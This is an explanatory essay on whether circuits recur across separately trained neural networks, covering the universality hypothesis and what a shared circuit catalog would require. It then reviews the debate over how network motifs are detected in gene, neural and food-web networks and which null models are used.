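# Is there a reusable catalog of circuits shared across neural networks?

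## Circuits, network motifs and the idea of a shared catalog

An artificial neural network computes its output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by fitting them to data. The network's builders choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it, and training does not produce an explanation of how the finished network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks work by studying the computations inside them. Much of this research involves finding circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that together produce one behavior, such as recognizing a car in a photograph.

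This work is slow, and its value depends a good deal on whether the results carry over to the next model. If separately trained networks contain the same circuits, researchers could record each circuit once in a shared catalog and look it up when a new model appears. If each network has its own circuits, researchers have to start again each time. The difference matters most to auditors, who investigate AI models for undesirable behavior, knowledge or aims and rarely have years to spend on one system.

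Systems biologists had a similar hope in 2002, when Uri Alon's research group found that a few small wiring patterns, called network motifs, occur unusually often in many different networks. Interpretability researchers later borrowed the idea.

### The parts of a neural network

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common rule, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input.

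Most current language models are transformers, which have some further structure. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back into it. An attention head moves information between positions: for each token it computes how much weight to give to other tokens in the text, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) contains a layer of neurons and works on one position at a time. If a(k) and m(k) stand for what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer k add, the stream after L layers is

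h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L),

where h(0) represents the original token.

Because these contributions add up, any component can influence any later one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out. A diagram of every possible influence would therefore connect almost every component to every later one, so the interesting question is which connections matter for a given behavior. The diagram's size also depends on what one counts as a unit. Li and Subramani studied models with roughly two to four billion weights. These have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes if one counts individual neurons in the MLP blocks.

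Individual neurons are hard to catalog because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-classification network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and usually work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several features. For large language models this remains a hypothesis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

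To pull the features apart, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute values in z times a constant λ, pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of z is then a candidate feature, and a researcher (or another model) names it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Some of the method's known faults make a catalog harder to build. Barez and colleagues note that autoencoders can contain duplicate features, that a specific feature can absorb the direction of a more general one, and that the features found can change with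 the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. So when a feature found in one model doesn't appear in another, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than a real difference between the models.

### What a circuit is and how researchers test one

A circuit is a network subgraph that is causally responsible for a behavior. Its nodes can be neurons, features or whole components, and its edges are the connections that carry information between them.

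In a middle layer of InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. It is connected to window and wheel detectors in earlier layers by weights that depend on position, so it responds when windows appear in the upper part of the image patch it covers and wheels in the lower part. Someone who knows what the earlier detectors respond to can tell from the weights roughly how the neuron detects a car. In the next layer, the network has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

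Reading weights gives a hypothesis about what a circuit does, and interventions test it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off part of a network, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what depends on it. If the recipe above is right, ablating the wheel detectors should weaken the car neuron's response to cars. Activation patching is more delicate. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, say a photograph of a car and the same photograph with the wheels painted out, and copies the activations of chosen parts from one run into the other. If M is some measure of the output, the effect of a set of parts S on an input x is

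effect of S = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced).

A large effect is evidence that S carries information the behavior relies on.

A circuit is necessary for a behavior if removing it degrades the behavior, and sufficient if it reproduces the behavior alone while the rest of the network carries activations from an altered input. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behavior. Networks often have backup routes for the same behavior. A catalog of circuits would therefore cover the main mechanisms and leave some of the behavior unexplained.

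Researchers also look for circuits at different scopes. Some average over many examples of a task and report one circuit for it. Others draw an attribution graph, which records how strongly features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The word "circuit" can refer to either, although only the first is a claim about how a model performs the task in general.

### The universality hypothesis

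The idea that circuits might recur across networks is older, but in 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave it the form that most later work cites. Their first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. Their second is that weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can rigorously study and understand. Their third, which they call universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This claim is also known as the universality hypothesis.

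"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presented universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks, as one of three speculative claims. It compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The paper's evidence for universality was mainly that a couple of simple detectors, such as those for curves, had been found in several vision models, and it called this evidence anecdotal.

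They set a stricter standard for proof. Finding neurons in two networks whose activations rise and fall together is not enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would also correlate strongly, even though they are importantly different features. One would have to characterize several features carefully and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, one would then have to find matching features across several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. This standard is useful to keep in mind when later studies report that two models "share" something.

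Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive if universality turned out to be false, but that it would have to change. They compared this case to anatomy in a world where every animal species had a completely unrelated body plan, and biologists would probably study little besides humans and a few domestic animals. Researchers would similarly have to concentrate on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year." If universality held in its strongest sense, they could build a "periodic table of visual features". In intermediate cases, only some lessons would transfer between models.

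Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) extended the image to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They hoped for a "periodic table of neural circuits" that software could consult automatically whenever researchers interpret a new model. They added that if the details differ completely from model to model, it makes little sense to spend much manual labor on them, and researchers should instead work on automated methods for monitoring higher-level representations. Universality therefore affects how a field with a limited number of researchers should spend its time, in addition to being scientifically interesting.

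### Gene networks and the borrowed idea of a motif

A cell uses only some of its genes at any given time. Proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA near particular genes and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies those genes into RNA, the first step towards making the proteins they encode. Transcription factors are themselves encoded by genes, so one can regulate the production of another, or even of itself. Biologists record these relations as a directed graph. Each node stands for a gene together with its protein, and an arrow from X to Y means that protein X regulates gene Y. Some versions mark each arrow as activating or repressing. The graph usually leaves out the strength, speed and conditions of regulation, which are biologically important.

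A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs significantly more often in a network than in randomized versions of that network. In the feedforward loop, for example, X acts on Z both directly and through a third node, Y. The randomized networks serve as a null model, showing what chance and known constraints alone would produce. This comparison is needed because any graph with enough arrows contains many copies of most small patterns.

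Olah and colleagues took the term "circuit motif" from systems biology and used it for abstract patterns that recurred in InceptionV1 and other vision models. One is equivariance, in which a family of detectors repeats the same wiring in rotated form, as curve detectors for different angles do. They call another "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right; the two inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either. A third motif is superposition, as in the car example. They thought motifs might in the long run matter more than individual circuits, because understanding one helps researchers understand every network where it occurs.

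But the concept changed when it was borrowed. A feedforward loop is defined by its arrows alone, so a computer can count its copies and compare the count with a null model. A union over cases also depends on what the neurons respond to. If we didn't know that one pathway handles left-facing heads and the other right-facing heads, we couldn't tell the union from any other merging of two pathways. Olah and colleagues identified their motifs by inspection and did not compare counts with randomized networks. Results about motifs in one sense therefore can't be assumed to hold for motifs in the other.

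### Four meanings of "the same circuit"

The same ambiguity affects the whole question of a catalog. When someone reports that two networks contain the same circuit, they can mean at least four things:

- The same wiring pattern: the connections have the same arrangement, whatever the nodes respond to. This is the sense in which biologists count network motifs.
- The same features: both networks represent the same properties of the input, perhaps in different places and with different neurons.
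- The same algorithm: both reach the answer by the same steps.
- The same parts in the same roles: a particular neuron or attention head in one network has a counterpart in the other that does the same specialized job.

Gurnee and colleagues draw similar distinctions. Their representational, algorithmic and implementation universality correspond roughly to shared features, a shared algorithm and shared parts. They add functional universality, which means only that two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. They have no separate category for bare wiring, a category that comes from biology. They stress that each kind of universality is usually a matter of degree.

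An invented example shows how the senses differ. Two tiny networks each receive two inputs, a and b, which are either 0 or 1, and must output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Network A has hidden neurons p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 1), and outputs p − 2q. Network B has hidden neurons r = ReLU(a − b) and s = ReLU(b − a), and outputs r + s.

| Switches on | A: p | A: q | A: output | B: r | B: s | B: output |
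|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically and have the same wiring. Each input connects to both hidden neurons, a pattern biologists call a bi-fan, and both hidden neurons connect to the output. But the networks have no features in common and use different algorithms. Network A counts how many switches are on and corrects the total when the count reaches two. Network B compares the switches in each direction and never represents a count. Marking each connection as positive or negative would show that the networks differ, but not how.

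A third network, C, works like A except that it splits the counting neuron p into two neurons, each carrying half the count. C has the same features and algorithm as A, although the count is now a direction, the sum of the two neurons. Its wiring is different, and no single neuron plays the role of p. A catalog indexed by wiring would therefore group A with B, while one indexed by algorithm would group A with C.

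Larger networks show the same separation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. This can be done by sorting the list and checking the result, or by counting and looking for duplicates. Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers for six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks solve at least 96 percent of cases, so accuracy gives almost no clue to which procedure a network follows. They also cite a proof-of-concept problem from earlier work in which one algorithm can fit several circuits in a network and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

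The senses differ in how much they help someone transfer knowledge between models. A shared algorithm lets an auditor predict how a new model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, but gives little help in finding where to intervene. Shared parts would help with both. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They judge that the evidence favors the weak form, and warn that, if so, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalize to others.

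### What a catalog entry must contain

A catalog entry records a circuit's parts, its function, the evidence for it and a rule for recognizing it in another model. The table below shows what an entry for the car detector might look like. The last two rows are partly a sketch of what a full entry would need.

| Field | Entry for the car detector |
|---|---|
| Parts | Window and wheel detectors in earlier layers of InceptionV1; a car neuron in a middle layer; the weights between them |
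| Function | Responds to cars by combining windows above with wheels below |
| Evidence | The spatial arrangement of the weights; the drop in the car neuron's response after ablation of its inputs, on car images and on others |
| Recognition rule | Find window and wheel features in the new model from their responses to test images; look for a later feature with the same arrangement of weights; ablate its inputs and check that the response to cars falls |

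The recognition rule makes a description of one model reusable for others, and it is the hardest part to write. It must first specify the unit of comparison. A neuron-by-neuron search would find the car detector in the middle layer of InceptionV1 but miss it one layer later, where cars are represented by neurons that also respond to dogs.

Small choices in the rule can also decide the answer. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary version with one trained with 75 percent of its weights held at zero. The two versions' circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline, but much more when compared by their ten top-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the ties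 had been broken by a fixed rule. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap fell sharply. Their benchmark is synthetic and narrow, so the particular numbers may not generalize. But the lesson for a catalog seems general, which is that whether two models share a circuit has no definite answer until someone states what to extract, what to compare and how to break ties.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to judge whether two models share an algorithm without first describing that algorithm. They make altered copies of each model by changing only parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then test whether each model's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered copy or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the copy is always closer. It is 1 if neither tends to be closer, in which case the two models count as running the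 same algorithm. On the rearrangement task, networks built on different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting and counting networks scored 0.01. Researchers must still locate the circuit in both models before using this method, because they need to know which parts lie outside it.

The evidence field needs similar care. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism behind one behavior. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made direct comparison impossible. A catalog that had accepted either account as it stood would have passed on the error to its users. Lan and colleagues want a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. They cite a precedent from biology,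 a standard for the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment (which measures the activity of many genes at once) so that others can interpret and reproduce it.

That minimum is still unsettled for circuits, but its outline is fairly clear. It should include necessity and sufficiency. Li and Subramani argue for two more properties, consistency and specificity. Consistency is how far the same parts recur in a task's circuit across examples of that task. Specificity is how much more a task's circuit matters to that task than other tasks' circuits do. Without specificity, an entry for "addition" might describe parts that the model uses for everything. Barez and colleagues would add stability, meaning that the finding holds when the random seed, method settings or prompt wording changes.

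Finally, an entry should list the models in which the recognition rule succeeded and those in which it failed. Gurnee and colleagues observe that universality always concerns a particular change, such as a new random seed, a larger model, another architecture or different training data. They consider a new seed the smallest of these changes, and a circuit that recurs under a new seed may not recur under the others. The entry should also state how often the rule finds a match in networks with scrambled weights, where there should be nothing to find. These networks serve as a baseline, as randomized networks do for network motifs.

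## Counting wiring patterns in biological networks

Biologists were the first to test on a large scale whether very different networks share the same wiring patterns. Counting the patterns is easy with a computer, but deciding what count to expect by chance is hard, and biologists have disagreed about that since 2004.

### How motif detection works

Most studies follow a procedure that Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, applied to networks from biology and engineering. It has four steps:

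1. List every connected group of three nodes and sort the groups by wiring pattern. Three nodes can form 13 different patterns. Then do the same for groups of four, which can form 199.
2. Rewire the network at random. Pick two arrows, say from U to V and from X to Y, and exchange their targets, so that U points to Y and X points to V. Skip the exchange if either of the new arrows already exists. Thousands of exchanges scramble the wiring but leave every node with as many incoming and outgoing arrows as before.
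3. Count the patterns again in the rewired network, and repeat this for about 1,000 rewired networks.
4. Compute a Z-score for each pattern:

Z = (count in the real network − mean count in the rewired networks) / standard deviation in the rewired networks.

Milo and colleagues called a pattern a motif if fewer than 1 percent of the rewired networks contained as many copies as the real network. In their supplement, they also required the pattern to occur at least four times with completely different nodes and its count to exceed the mean count in the rewired networks by more than 10 percent. The 10 percent threshold excludes patterns with a tiny excess that looks significant only because the rewired counts hardly vary.

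Patterns also contain smaller patterns, which complicates the test. If feedforward loops are common, then any four-node pattern that includes a feedforward loop will probably be common too. So before testing four-node patterns, Milo and colleagues adjusted the rewired networks until they had the same three-node counts as the real network. They measured the remaining mismatch as

E = Σ |V(real) − V(rewired)| / (V(real) + V(rewired)),

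where V is the count of one three-node pattern and the sum runs over all 13. The program kept every exchange of arrows that lowered E and occasionally kept one that raised it, so as not to get stuck, until E reached zero.

A pattern's Z-score depends on which features of the network the rewiring preserves. Those features can't contribute to the score, but any feature the rewiring destroys can, even if it has nothing to do with the pattern's usefulness.

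### The count in E. coli

The best-known example is the gene regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*. Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues assembled it from a database and a literature search in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (2002). Its 424 nodes are operons, groups of neighboring genes that the cell copies into RNA together. Of the 577 interactions in the data, 58 are cases where a transcription factor regulates its own production. The other 519 are arrows between different nodes, or about 1.22 per node.

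These arrows form 40 feedforward loops. To judge whether that is a lot, suppose first that the 519 arrows had fallen between the nodes completely at random. With N nodes and E arrows, the chance of an arrow from one given node to another is about E/N². There are about N³ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and a feedforward loop needs three arrows, so the expected number is

N³ × (E/N²)³ = (E/N)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8.

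Counts of rare patterns in such random graphs roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Here the standard deviation would be about 1.35 and the Z-score about 28.

The rewired networks of Milo and colleagues are a stricter comparison. They contained 7 ± 3 feedforward loops, and the Z-score drops to 10. The baseline is higher because the rewiring preserves hubs, the few transcription factors that regulate very many operons. X needs two outgoing arrows, Y needs one incoming and one outgoing, and Z needs two incoming. If we connect arrows at random but respect each node's numbers, the expected count is therefore roughly

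[Σ out(out − 1)] × [Σ in × out] × [Σ in(in − 1)] / E³,

where "in" and "out" are the numbers of arrows entering and leaving a node and each sum runs over all nodes. A transcription factor with 50 targets adds 50 × 49 = 2,450 to the first sum. Ten factors with five targets each also have 50 targets in total, but they add only 200. Shen-Orr and colleagues found that *E. coli* has an average of about five targets per factor and a long tail of factors with many more.

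The choice between these two baselines matters little for *E. coli*, because 40 loops is far above both. The 40 loops are not fully independent, as only 10 different transcription factors occupy the X position in them. Most of the excess is in loops that Shen-Orr and colleagues call coherent, where X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its indirect effect through Y. They counted 34 coherent loops, compared with 4.4 ± 3 in randomized networks, but only 6 incoherent loops, where the signs differ, compared with 2.5 ± 2.

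### The same motifs in cells, worms and chips

Milo and colleagues did the same for many other networks. The table gives their feedforward loop counts for yeast, for the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* (counting only neurons joined by at least five synapses) and for one of five electronic logic chips. The column for randomly placed arrows gives (E/N)³, calculated from their node and arrow counts.

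| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Feedforward loops | Expected with randomly placed arrows | Count in rewired networks | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 1.8 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 3.6 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 252 | 509 | 125 | 8.2 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Logic chip s15850 | 10,383 | 14,240 | 424 | 2.6 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

The worm's nervous system has about fifteen times as many feedforward loops as networks with randomly placed connections, but only about 1.4 times as many as rewired networks in which each neuron keeps the same number of connections. The number of connections per neuron therefore accounts for most of the apparent excess, and some further constraint might account for the rest.

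All of these networks also had more bi-fans, in which two sources each act on the same two targets, than expected. *E. coli* had 203 bi-fans, compared with an expected 47 ± 12, yeast had 1,812 compared with 300 ± 40, and the worm had 127 compared with 55 ± 13. The expected number depends slightly on the method. Shen-Orr and colleagues, who didn't hold the three-node counts constant, had estimated 57 ± 14 for *E. coli*.

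Other networks had different motifs. In food webs, where arrows run from predator to prey, feedforward loops were rarer than expected. All seven webs had an excess of the bi-parallel pattern, in which a predator eats two species that both eat a fourth. Five also had an excess of simple three-step food chains, but the evidence for this is weaker. Little Rock Lake, for instance, had 3,219 chains against an expected 3,120 ± 50, an excess of about 3 percent, which is below the supplement's 10 percent minimum. Chips built to multiply fractions had feedback loops, and pages on the World Wide Web had patterns with many mutual links.

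Milo and colleagues suggested that some networks share feedforward loops and bi-fans because they process information, carrying signals from sensors to effectors, whereas food webs carry energy. They wrote, "Motifs may thus define universal classes of networks." They also acknowledged that their method would miss a pattern that was functionally important but not unusually common.

Raw Z-scores are a poor way to compare networks, because they tend to grow with network size. The chip's score of 285 doesn't make its loops 28 times as important as those of *E. coli*. In 2004 the group therefore compared whole profiles, in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004). A network's significance profile lists the Z-scores of all the patterns of a given size, scaled so that the list has length 1:

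SP(i) = Z(i) / √(Z(1)² + Z(2)² + …).

Networks from unrelated fields had very similar profiles, and the group called clusters of similar networks superfamilies. One superfamily contained the gene regulation networks of microorganisms. The worm's neurons were in another, together with networks of genes that control development, according to the news item *All in the network family*. *E. coli* and the worm, which had shared two motifs in 2002, were therefore in different superfamilies when the comparison covered all the patterns.

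### Networks with motifs but no selection

Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, noted that researchers often treat the prevalence of motifs, or unusually common wiring patterns, as evidence that evolution selected them for a specific function. The most influential criticism of this inference came from Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*.

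They argue that rewiring removes the effect of distance. In a rewired worm, a neuron in the head is as likely to connect to one in the tail as to its neighbor. In the real worm, neurons sit in clusters and mostly connect to others nearby. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A is also fairly close to C, so three-way connections will be common even if none of them does anything useful. This clustering gives them a high Z-score when the real worm is compared with rewired networks, so they are counted as a motif.

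To show that this is a practical problem, they built a toy network. They placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. The connection rule didn't favor any pattern. They ran the standard test against 2,000 rewired versions. The three motifs that Milo and colleagues had reported for *C. elegans* (the feedforward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern) all had Z-scores above 2. Somewhat to their surprise, the toy network also reproduced the worm's full profile of three-node patterns fairly well. They stressed that they weren't proposing the grid as a realistic model of a worm.

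Distance means little in a gene network, where a transcription factor can bind DNA anywhere. For such networks they made a related argument about growth. Under preferential attachment, a network grows one node at a time and each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. This produces hubs like those in many biological networks, again without any selection for patterns. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues tried two versions:

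- Arrows always run from older nodes to newer ones. The feedforward loop was always overrepresented.
- Each arrow's direction is random. The feedforward loop was underrepresented.

The first result occurs partly because every arrow runs from an older node to a newer one, so no path can return to its start. Feedback loops are therefore impossible, and every triangle is a feedforward loop. Rewiring does not preserve the order in which the nodes arrived. Someone who ran the standard test on both networks would conclude that evolution had favored the feedforward loop in one and disfavored it in the other, although the networks differed only in the rule for drawing arrowheads.

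They also objected that nobody believes food webs are random, so an ecologist learns very little from rejecting that hypothesis. Their other objection was to the superfamilies. Comparing profiles requires the same null model for every network, but a null model that accounts for distance might suit neurons and be useless for genes. Two networks could then look alike because the shared null model is wrong for both.

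Artzy-Randrup and colleagues disputed what one can infer from a high Z-score, not the counts themselves, and they agreed that motif research had led to useful experiments. For molecular networks, they suggested comparing organisms as a possible way forward. If the same motif tends to control a particular protein in many different species, that would strengthen the case for selection.

### What geometry does and doesn't reproduce

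Milo's group replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to comment on "Network Motifs"* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004). Itzkovitz and Alon, who had both co-written the response, then worked out in detail which patterns geometry produces, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They took the worry seriously and noted that it predated the dispute. The researchers who first mapped the worm's wiring had speculated that its many triangles might simply come from dense connections within neighborhoods.

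In their model, N nodes lie on a lattice with d dimensions, and the probability of an arrow decays with distance over a range R. Each node has k outgoing arrows on average. A neighborhood contains about Rᵈ nodes and behaves like a small random graph, so by the formula above it should contain about k³ feedforward loops. There are N/Rᵈ neighborhoods. The total is therefore proportional to

N × k³ / Rᵈ,

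whereas a rewired version of the whole network has only about k³. The first number grows with the size of the network and the second doesn't, so in a large enough geometric network feedforward loops always become a motif. This confirms the critics' point mathematically.

But the same reasoning applies to other patterns. In a large geometric network, almost every pattern with at least as many arrows as nodes becomes a motif (the exceptions contain two-way connections). In most real networks, only some of these patterns are motifs. This suggests that geometry, or at least this simple kind of geometry, doesn't fully explain which patterns become motifs.

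Itzkovitz and Alon also looked for ratios between pattern counts that geometry fixes, regardless of the number of dimensions or exactly how distance affects connections. One is the ratio of feedback loops to feedforward loops. One-way arrows joining three nodes in a triangle can be arranged in eight ways, of which two are feedback loops and six are feedforward loops. If the arrows' directions don't depend on the nodes' positions, the ratio must be 1 to 3.

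Hubs can change this ratio, because X in a feedforward loop has two outgoing arrows and no node in a feedback loop has more than one. So they also compared pairs of four-node patterns whose nodes have the same numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows, so that hubs wouldn't affect the ratio. They also considered a version of the model in which arrows tend to point in one direction in space. The worm's network might be like this, since its sensory neurons are mostly in the head and signals flow from them towards motor neurons. The table shows two of the ratios.

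| Network | Feedback to feedforward loops | Matched pair of four-node patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric model, no preferred direction | 1 : 3 | 2 : 1 |
| Geometric model, all arrows in one direction | 0 : 1 | 0.8 : 1 |
| *C. elegans*, all connections | 1 : 22 | 0.84 : 1 |
| *C. elegans*, strong connections only | no feedback loops | 0.08 : 1 |

The first model clearly fails for the worm, but the second does surprisingly well on the full wiring, as Itzkovitz and Alon acknowledged. Its main failure there is that it has no two-way connections, while the worm has many. On the strong connections, which Milo and colleagues analyzed in 2002, it is off by a factor of ten on the matched pair.

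Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that geometry alone doesn't explain the motifs among strong connections and that biological function probably plays a part. The first conclusion seems well supported for the models they tried, but the second is more of a guess, because ruling out simple geometric models leaves many other explanations open. A worm's neurons come in types, grow at different times and follow particular routes through the body, and any of these could shift the ratios without selection for a three-neuron pattern.

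In some networks, geometry explains most of the patterns that seem unusually common or rare. *Optimized Null Model for Protein Structure Networks* (2009) examined graphs showing which parts of a folded protein touch each other. Almost all of the patterns it analyzed were significantly common or rare compared with null models that ignored space. Only 5 to 11 of 29, depending on the protein, were significant compared with a null model based on random points in three-dimensional space.

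### More trouble with null models

The choice of null model changed the results most sharply for yeast's metabolic network, in which the nodes are chemicals that the cell converts into one another. In *Stability from Structure*, Van Nes, Bellomo and colleagues (2008) tested an earlier study's claim that biological networks favor motifs whose activity tends to settle down after a disturbance. They first used that study's null model, which placed arrows completely at random. When they switched to rewiring that kept the number of arrows at each node, the results became "almost completely opposite", with overrepresented motifs now underrepresented and vice versa.

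The cause was two-way connections. About a third of the reactions in their model of yeast are reversible, so chemicals often influence each other in both directions. Randomly placed arrows almost never form a two-way pair, so patterns with several such pairs looked highly enriched. One of these patterns never appeared in the random networks, so its standard deviation was zero and its Z-score was infinite. Rewiring kept the two-way pairs, and the pattern once among the most enriched fell to the bottom of the ranking. Van Nes and colleagues found no support in this network for the claim about stability.

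Milo and colleagues had already used the stricter kind of null model in 2002, so this reversal doesn't count against their results, but it does show how much a single missing constraint can matter. Motif scores also depend on decisions about the data. When van Nes and colleagues removed chemicals that mostly carry energy or hydrogen between reactions, the scores of some motifs changed considerably.

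*Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (Fodor, Brand and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the statistics even when the null model is the intended one. Directly estimating a probability of one in ten billion would require about ten billion rewired networks. Researchers instead generate perhaps a thousand, compute a Z-score and convert it into a probability by assuming that the counts follow a normal distribution. Fodor and colleagues showed that the counts often don't. In one published study, a Z-score of 2,011.9 implied a probability of about 10 to the power −878,959, but they calculated that no pattern in that network could have a probability below 10 to the power −20,538.

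They also found that repeated runs can disagree. They ran the standard rewiring program four times for the same pattern on a more recent and much larger *E. coli* network, generating 10,000 rewired networks each time. One run gave a probability of 0.011 and another gave 10⁻²⁹. Each rewired network is only a few thousand exchanges away from the previous one, so a run can sample only similar networks and miss the rest.

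A third problem is that the counts of different patterns are not independent. In the *E. coli* rewirings, the number of feedforward loops had a correlation of −0.999 with the number of open forks, in which one node acts on two others that aren't connected to each other. This is almost unavoidable because rewiring preserves the number of arrows leaving each node, and therefore the number of pairs of arrows that leave the same node. Nearly every pair that isn't part of a feedforward loop is an open fork. A study that lists both an excess of loops and a shortage of forks is therefore counting one finding twice.

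Testing many patterns makes these problems worse. There are more than 1.5 million possible six-node patterns, so at least one will probably reach a p-value of one in a million by chance. Fodor and colleagues also mention a study of human gene networks that classified 12 of the 13 three-node patterns as motifs. A label that applies to nearly every pattern seems unlikely to identify a network's special building blocks.

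This criticism probably doesn't affect the original *E. coli* result very much. For the coherent feedforward loop, Shen-Orr and colleagues compared the real count directly with the counts in 1,000 randomized networks instead of relying on a normal distribution. Fewer than one in a thousand randomized networks had as many loops. They got the same results with two methods of generating the networks, only one of which worked by exchanging arrows. They also tested few patterns, and the excess was large. The criticism applies more strongly to the many later studies that used standard software and reported every pattern above a threshold.

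### Which findings survived

A better test would consider several explanations for the wiring at once. Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, did this using a method from the study of social networks. An exponential random graph model assigns every possible network x a probability

P(x) = (1/κ) × exp(θ₁z₁(x) + θ₂z₂(x) + …).

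Each z counts a feature of the network, such as arrows, hubs or closed triangles, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting the model means finding the θ values that make the real network most probable. If the θ for closed triangles is clearly above zero, the network has more of them than expected from its other features. The method is somewhat like a regression with several explanatory variables, whereas rewiring tests one pattern at a time.

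Stivala and Lomi fitted such models to the *E. coli* and yeast networks from 2002, and the feedforward loop passed this much more demanding test in both organisms. Their models included terms for hubs, for two-step paths from X through Y to Z, and for closure, where a direct arrow from X to Z turns such a path into a feedforward loop. The closure term was around 3 in all four *E. coli* models, with 95 percent confidence intervals that excluded zero. It was also positive in all three yeast models, though in one the interval started at only 0.04.

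Stivala and Lomi also simulated 100 networks from each fitted model and counted the bi-fans. Both real networks had far more bi-fans than the simulated ones, even though the simulations reproduced the hubs and the feedforward loops.

The *E. coli* network contains no three-node feedback loops, but the simulated networks had almost none either, even though no term in the models discouraged them. Their absence in *E. coli* therefore does not support some researchers' suggestion that evolution avoids them. Shen-Orr and colleagues had made much the same point in 2002, when over 80 percent of their randomized networks also lacked feedback loops.

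The closure term in these models isn't a plain count of feedforward loops, so a positive value is evidence of a tendency to close two-step paths and only indirect evidence of a motif. The models were also fitted to the same 2002 data, so they can confirm that the excess is in those data but not that it would remain in a more complete map. Nor does a model fitted to a finished network show how the network grew. For example, when a cell duplicates a gene that has two regulators, the copy may keep both, which produces a bi-fan without any selection for that pattern. Milo and colleagues did report that their motifs recurred among unrelated genes, which makes duplication less likely to be the whole explanation.

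The evidence for *C. elegans* is less clear. Stivala and Lomi couldn't find a model with triangles that worked for the male worm's nervous system. The claim that the worm has unusually many feedforward loops still rests on a modest excess over rewired networks and on evidence that simple geometric models don't fit. I would call the claim plausible but unproven if there weren't a separate problem with how the loops are drawn.

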